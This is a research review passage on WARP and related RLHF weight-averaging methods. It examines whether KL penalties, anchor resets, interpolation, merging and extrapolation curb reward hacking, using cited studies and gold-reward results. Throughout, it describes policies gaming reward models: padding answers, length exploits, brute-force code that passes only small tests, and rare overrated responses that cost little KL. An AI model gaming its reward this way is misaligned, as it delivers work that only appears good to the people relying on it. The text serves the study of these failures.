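Without that test, the team had to infer hacking from KL. They say the run without a penalty gained reward "largely through hacking", citing its exploding KL. This is very likely right for such an extreme run, but the inference is much less reliable for two policies whose KL values differ moderately.

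### What a low KL rules out

The case for using KL is that a reward model is most accurate on responses like those in its training data, which usually resemble the SFT model's. For a single training method, Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward peaked at consistent KL values. A run that stops before the peak therefore avoids the worst of the decline that follows.

They advise against using KL to compare different methods, however, and WARP is a different method from ordinary REINFORCE. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal at little cost in KL. Their own KL penalty experiment shows what can go wrong, because the penalty improved the proxy reward at a given KL, as WARP does, but not the gold reward. (The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)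 takes a more favourable view, that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimization at a given KL.)

Merging could lower KL without removing any exploit. Suppose two policies have learned the same exploit and each has a KL of 100 nats, of which 40 come from changes the reward encouraged in both and 60 from random drift unique to its run. If KL grows with the square of the change, a plain average keeps the 40 and halves the 60, for a total of 70. The merged policy uses the exploit about as often as before, yet its trade-off between proxy reward and KL looks better. Averaging would weaken exploits that only one run had found, but both policies train against the same reward model on the same prompts, so they are likely to share at least the easiest ones.

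A low KL does limit how far a policy can exploit the reward model if very large errors are rare enough. For normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, the average error can't rise by more than

σ × √( 2 × KL )

The limit is two standard deviations at 2 nats and more than eleven at 65 nats, which is within the range that WARP's policies covered. The guarantee is therefore meaningful very close to the SFT model but nearly meaningless at the KL values where WARP's reward advantage was largest.

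Even a tiny KL does not protect against some kinds of error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward at arbitrarily small KL, with almost no gain in quality.

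These policies occasionally give a response that the reward model greatly overrates. Suppose the SFT model writes a certain response once in 500 million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 10,000 points. A policy that writes it once in 1,000 attempts gains 10 points of average proxy reward. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is only about 0.01 nats, because it behaves exactly like the SFT model the other 999 times.

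Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and mostly found scores that were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02 points. So this extreme failure looks unlikely for reward models like these. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit. But the proof requires the errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

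Measuring distance with the chi-squared divergence instead of KL might give better protection, because it penalizes a rare response that becomes common much more heavily. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio of the new probability to the old one and subtracts 1. In the example above, it is about 500, compared with 0.01 nats for KL. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that a penalty based on this divergence guarantees some improvement in the true reward under its definition of reward hacking. In the paper's benchmark environments, chi-squared penalties often achieved a higher true reward than KL penalties.

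Ordinary exploits are a more practical concern, because the SFT model already produces them. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the starting model is equally likely to produce two outputs, their relative probability in the exact solution of the penalized objective depends only on the proxy reward. An SFT model might be as likely to write a padded answer as a concise one. With β = 0.1, an undeserved reward lead of 0.2 points would then make the padded answer about seven times as likely. An equivalent shift towards good answers would incur the same KL penalty.

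Staying close to the starting model can preserve bad behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studied settings where some of the answers a grader accepts are hacks. In one of them, training by itself made hacking less common. Raising the KL penalty to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because it held the policy to the base model's mixture of honest and hacked answers. The penalty helps only if that mixture is better than the one training would reach without it.

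### Tests of similar methods against a gold reward

Other groups have tested parts of WARP's approach with the kind of control that WARP's experiments lacked. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) studied an anchor that stays fixed for many steps and is then replaced by the current policy. The experiments used the Reddit summarization task, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model supplying the gold reward. The table shows how often each policy's summary scored higher than a reference summary under the gold model.

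| Policy | Fixed SFT anchor | Anchor with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In theory, resetting the anchor affects the best possible policy in the same way as lowering β, but for the smaller Pythia model, no value of β with a fixed anchor matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues explain that between resets, once the reward levels off, the policy settles into a flatter region, where small changes to its weights matter less. They found that the reward model also predicts the gold model's preferences better for the responses the policy generates there.

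This is encouraging for WARP, since it shows that a looser constraint on drift does not always lead to more hacking. But the benefit may not carry over to WARP's anchor, which continuously follows the policy about 100 steps behind, so the policy may never have time to settle. The resets also worked less well on a second task, following general instructions, where they beat a fixed anchor by half a point for one of three model sizes and lost to it for the other two. Penalizing large gradients directly, with no KL penalty, worked best for all three sizes.

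*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used its gold reward to compare three ways of choosing where each round of training starts: continuing from the latest policy, returning to the SFT model, and using LITI. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. With LITI, the gold reward improved steadily on average, but the most severely overoptimized runs didn't recover. Returning to the SFT model was the most robust choice, and LITI never outperformed it.

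The study suggests that interpolating part of the way back to the initialization removes some hacking but not all of it. However, it tested LITI on single policies without SLERP or an EMA anchor, and it trained a new reward model every round, so it didn't test WARP as a whole. LITI worked better with the larger of the study's two reward models, and WARP's was larger still. But WARP keeps the same reward model in every iteration, so an exploit that survives the interpolation continues to earn reward in the next.

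### Longer answers at the same KL

Reward models often favour long answers, and Ramé and colleagues checked whether WARP policies exploited this. The policies' answers grew longer as KL increased. At the same KL, they were also longer in the third iteration than in the first, so the policy with the better balance of reward and KL was more affected by this exploit.

Part of the gain in side-by-side scores between the first and third iterations could also come from length, if the judges favoured longer answers, as people and language models often do. The paper reports no adjustment for length.

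To counter the length bias, the team trained one policy from the SFT model with a length penalty, subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length. If the unit is a token, 320 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.16 points, which equals the gap between the two fixed-anchor runs. This policy's answers were much shorter than those of policies trained without the penalty. Merging it with an unpenalized policy by SLERP reduced the length bias and improved the balance between reward and KL. The team suggests that policies trained on different rewards are more diverse, so they gain more from merging.

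The length penalty works only because the team knew which exploit to look for. Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction in direct preference optimization changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't reduce overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Policies can switch to other exploits when length no longer raises the reward, and the WARP experiments didn't test for any others.

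### Variety of responses

Training on a reward can also make a policy's answers more alike, which is a drawback for creative work. The team had policies answer the same prompt twice and compared the two answers with BLEURT, a learned measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Similarity rose strongly with KL, both during training and along the LITI curve.

KL from the SFT model is a good guide to how much variety a policy has lost. Interpolating back towards the SFT model restores variety, and a method that reaches the same reward with less KL should lose less of it. But a varied policy can still hack the reward, for example by padding its answers in many different ways.

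## What do other policy-averaging methods show, and which laboratories use them?

WARP combines a moving anchor, a merge of separate runs and an interpolation towards the starting point. Other methods use only one of these steps, which makes its effect easier to see. Most tests of these methods measured how much a policy forgot or how well it balanced several proxy rewards, not reward hacking. Of two studies that came closer, one found that updating the anchor delays the fall in quality in direct preference optimization (DPO), and the other suppressed a known exploit in code generation, although the policies didn't solve more problems. Google and Meta have both reported averaging weights in their own models, but not how much it reduced hacking.

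### Updating the reference model

DPO's loss compares the policy with a reference model, normally the SFT model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, updated this reference during training in two ways. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update moves the reference part of the way at every step:

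θ_ref ← α θ_policy + (1 − α) θ_ref

This is the formula for WARP's EMA anchor, but with a much larger α. The team mostly used 0.6 or 0.8, while WARP uses 0.01. If the policy moves steadily, a reference with α = 0.6 trails it by less than one step, and WARP's anchor trails by about 100.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that updating the reference might help by restoring the curvature of the loss. DPO trains the policy to favour the preferred response in each pair by a growing margin, measured relative to the reference. If m is that margin multiplied by β, the curvature contains the factor σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which falls from 0.25 at m = 0 to 0.045 at m = 3. DPO often lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, which moves probability to responses outside the dataset. The team suspects that training has trouble reversing this shift once the curvature is small. Updating the reference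 brings m back towards zero, where the curvature is larger. In a toy problem, both kinds of update kept more probability on responses in the dataset than ordinary DPO did.

The next table shows results for Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures include a correction for length.

| Starting model | Benchmark | Fixed reference | Soft update | Hard update |
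|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base, after supervised fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2 | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3 base, after supervised fine-tuning | Arena-Hard | 15.9% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Arena-Hard | 32.6% | 34.7% | 32.4% |

The gains were large for the weaker starting model and small for the stronger one. The team took the fixed-reference scores from another group's paper and copied its set-up, so differences in implementation could explain part of the gap.

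The team also ran its own baselines with Pythia models of 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses. With one setting for each kind of update, the hard update won more comparisons than it lost in 15 of 18 tests, and the soft update did so in 10 of 18. Many of the margins were only a few points, but the pattern resembles the results of Ackermann and colleagues, whose anchor also stayed fixed between resets.

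Gorbatovski and colleagues studied overoptimization by training Pythia policies on dialogue with several values of β. GPT-4 rated the policies' answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, policies trained with fixed and updated references received similar ratings. As KL increased, ratings began to fall earlier with a fixed reference and peaked higher with an updated one.

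This tests overoptimization as well as forgetting, because it shows quality falling as training pushes the policy further. It suggests that a looser anchor doesn't have to make overoptimization worse. But DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a policy in WARP learns from its own responses. If one of those responses exploits the reward model, the next update makes that response more likely. Ordinary DPO has no such feedback, so loosening the anchor is probably safer in DPO than in WARP.

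*Model Soup for Better RLHF* (2024) gives a more general reason to replace a frozen reference: the reference confines the policy to a narrow region of parameter space and may keep it from better solutions. Replacing the reference could also help the policy reach exploits that the frozen one would have prevented.

### Resetting the policy

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, resets the policy instead of the anchor. It keeps an exponential moving average of the policy's weights during training. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the initial model. It needs no change to the training objective, so it can work without a KL penalty.

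Because the average restarts from the initial model each time, every reset pulls the policy part of the way back. Let c be the share of the initial model that remains in the average when the reset comes. With an averaging rate of 0.01 and a reset every 120 steps, c is about 0.3. Suppose that the reward pushes the policy one unit further in the same direction between resets. If the policy is x units from the initial model after one reset, its distance after the next is at most

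(1 − c) × (x + 1)

The distance after each reset therefore levels off at no more than (1 − c)/c, or 2.3 units for c = 0.3, and can be one unit more just before the next reset. WARP's moving anchor sets no such limit within a run. Instead, WARP limits drift by ending each run and interpolating afterwards. Ramé and colleagues still list Elastic Reset among the methods most similar to WARP.

In tests that compared reward with drift from the initial model, Elastic Reset achieved higher reward with less drift. This is good evidence that it reduces forgetting, but weaker evidence that it reduces reward hacking, which can occur even at low KL divergence.

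### Interpolating to recover lost abilities

RLHF can make a model worse at tasks that the reward doesn't cover, such as translation or reading comprehension, a loss known as the alignment tax. A simple remedy is to train one policy and then average its weights with those of the SFT model, which amounts to using only the last step of WARP. According to Ramé and colleagues, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2024) merged models this way but did not use a moving anchor, merge several policies or repeat the process.

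*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports that interpolation reduces the alignment tax but also lowers the reward. The paper's method therefore combines the gradient at every training step with the difference between the SFT model and the pre-trained model, which steers the update towards directions that supervised fine-tuning also took. On Qwen and Llama models of 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the reward and reduced the alignment tax.

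Interpolation can also restore calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Some interpolated models are more accurate than either original model.

None of these measurements can distinguish reward hacking from forgetting. Suppose a policy has learned to pad its answers and has also become worse at translation. Interpolation might restore the translation score while leaving most of the padding in place. As the reward falls, the policy could be losing real quality, undeserved reward or both. Only a judge that is independent of the reward model can tell which.

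Liu and colleagues showed that interpolation roughly imitates training with a stronger KL penalty, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments a stronger penalty worked much like stopping earlier. Interpolating a single policy may therefore undo some hacking without raising the best quality the policy could have reached.

### Averaging policies trained on different rewards

In *Rewarded soups*, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023) trained one policy per reward from the same starting point, then averaged the policies' weights. They wanted to let a developer choose the balance between rewards after training, for example between complete summaries and factual ones. The usual alternative is to mix the rewards first and train a separate policy for each mixture.

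The team compared averaging two policies with training on mixed rewards, using LLaMA 7B and two reward models for each summarization task. They measured the area between an ideal point and the curve of achievable rewards, so lower is better. On news articles, averaging scored 0.367 and training on mixed rewards scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. Averaging the policies from two training runs therefore worked about as well as a series of runs on mixed rewards.

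These figures don't measure hacking, because each comparison used only rewards that the policies had trained on. An image captioning experiment came a little closer to measuring it. The team trained models on two measures of word overlap with human captions and evaluated them on other measures. Blended models generally did better than the unblended ones. But the other measures also compare wording with the same human captions, so a caption that gets an undeserved high score on one may also get one on the rest.

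Averaging could be more useful against hacking if the policies trained against different reward models, rather than the same one as in WARP. Suppose two reward models both overrate long answers, but only one overrates bullet points. If one policy trained against each, both would learn to write at length, but only one would be strongly rewarded for adding bullet points. Averaging the two policies equally would roughly halve the change towards bullet points and keep the change towards length. The team suggested that its method might reduce the effect of badly designed rewards, but didn't test this against a gold reward.

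One result from image generation does suggest that a second reward can correct a flaw in the first. A model trained on one aesthetic score did better on that same score after the team mixed in 10% or 20% of a model trained on another score. As with reward models, saving computation was part of the reason to average weights. In the captioning experiment, averaging the two models' predictions worked better than averaging their weights but took twice the computation.

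### Extrapolating past a trained policy

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, suppressed an exploit in competitive programming by extrapolating along the line through two models, past one of them, rather than interpolating between them. Their policies earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test whose input was shorter than a chosen limit. With a low limit, a slow brute-force program can earn the reward even though it would run out of time on larger inputs, whereas with no limit it has to pass every test.

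The team trained separate policies under limits from 100 to 1 million and under the full tests, all starting from the same SFT model. It then evaluated them on complete test suites from a different benchmark. These suites serve as the gold reward, so the study measures reward hacking, though only one mild and well-defined kind.

On hard problems, policies trained with loose rewards wrote more programs that exceeded the time or memory limit. Stricter rewards reduced these failures but led to more wrong answers and crashes. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

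To move between a loose and a strict policy, the team used

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_loose + α θ_strict

Values of α between 0 and 1 reproduced the behaviour of policies trained at intermediate strictness. Values above 1 reduced time and memory failures further than any training run had, but wrong answers kept increasing. The solve rate stayed nearly flat for α between −0.5 and 1.5. At extreme values the policies often ran out of tokens before giving a usable answer.

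The result for exact optima of the KL-penalized objective suggests why the two kinds of failure trade off. If both policies are exact optima with the same β, and averaging weights acts like averaging logits, then the policy at α is optimal for the reward (1 − α) R_loose + α R_strict.

| Program | Loose reward | Strict reward | Combined reward at α = 0.5 | Combined reward at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
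| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes only the small tests | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails a small test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When α is greater than 1, a program that passes only the small tests is worth less than one that fails them. The policy should then prefer a wrong program to a slow one, which matches what happened. The real policies were not exactly optimal, so the table explains the direction of the change but not its size.

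Some of the slow programs were also wrong, and the time limit had hidden their errors. When the team allowed 100 times as long, between 16% and 40% of the programs that had exceeded a limit passed every test. After further checks, the team reclassified 5% to 32% of these failures as correctness errors, but the trade-off remained.

Extrapolation therefore removed much of the exploit without making the policy more successful overall. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar substitution when they penalized length and accuracy fell. As a smaller benefit, programs from the policy at α = 2 ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on 141 problems that both solved. Nearly half of the hard problems were solved at some values of α but not at others, so drawing attempts from several policies could solve more of them.

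The method depends on knowing the exploit in advance and building a reward that encourages it. That is feasible for slow code, and perhaps for length. A developer could train one policy with a length penalty and one without, as Ramé and colleagues did for WARP, then extrapolate past the penalized policy instead of merging the two. The method is less useful against exploits nobody has noticed, where a general defence would matter most.

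The choice of line along which to extrapolate also matters. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier methods, ExPO and AlphaRL, that extrapolate along a single training run, for example from the SFT model through the DPO model. In the ideal case, going 1.5 times as far from the SFT model is equivalent to cutting the KL penalty by a third. Extrapolating this way magnifies the reward model's errors along with its correct judgements.

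*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the main directions of the weight updates change substantially more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. It proposes restricting gradients to trusted directions. WARP's interpolation is less selective because it shrinks the whole task vector by the same factor, including useful changes as well as exploits.

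### What WARP costs

WARP needs M training runs in each iteration. With M = 2 and five iterations, Ramé and colleagues trained ten policies, using about seven times as much computation as one ordinary run. If the two runs in each iteration are done in parallel, the procedure takes about 3.7 times as long as an ordinary run.

Ramé and colleagues call this extra training compute "a feature rather than a bug". They argue that WARP lets developers improve alignment by using more compute, as they already do in pre-training, because merging limits memorization and forgetting. WARP still produces a single model, so running it takes no extra compute. Because the runs exchange weights only at the end of each iteration, separate organizations could also train policies together while keeping their data and reward models private.

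The comparison with pre-training has a weakness, because pre-training brings a model closer to the text it is meant to predict, while more reinforcement learning brings a policy closer to whatever the reward model rates highly, including outputs it rates highly by mistake. WARP's last two iterations, which took 20,000 of the 66,000 training steps, raised the proxy reward but not the scores against other models.

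The side-by-side comparisons also don't show whether another use of the compute would have worked better. Merging five policies in a single iteration would take 45,000 steps, close to the 46,000 that WARP needed for its best iteration. A developer could also spend part of the budget on new preference labels between iterations.

### What laboratories report

Google has reported the most about its use of these methods. Its Gemma 2 technical report (2024) cites WARP and describes averaging models from post-training runs with different settings, which corresponds to WARP's merging stage. Unlike the full WARP procedure, this adds little computation for a developer who already tries several settings.

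The Gemma 3 report (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on improved versions of WARM, WARP and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-N sampling. Part of the reward came from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, and other parts came from running code and checking answers to mathematics problems.

Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) describes averaging models at the reward modelling, supervised fine-tuning and DPO stages. The models came from experiments with different data or settings. Averaging the reward models is close to WARM, but Meta cites earlier work on weight averaging. Cohere's Command A report (2025) describes merging models that specialize in different domains, both after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Cohere did this mainly to combine skills, as in other work on merging models for different tasks.

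These reports show that developers use weight averaging in released models, but not that it reduces reward hacking in those models. Showing that would require comparing the results of the same training with and without averaging, using a measure other than the reward model. Gemma 3 also differs from Gemma 2 in its data, architecture and other training methods, so its better benchmark scores can't be credited to WARM or WARP. A laboratory may have adopted averaging for other reasons, such as a small gain in benchmark scores or less variation between training runs.
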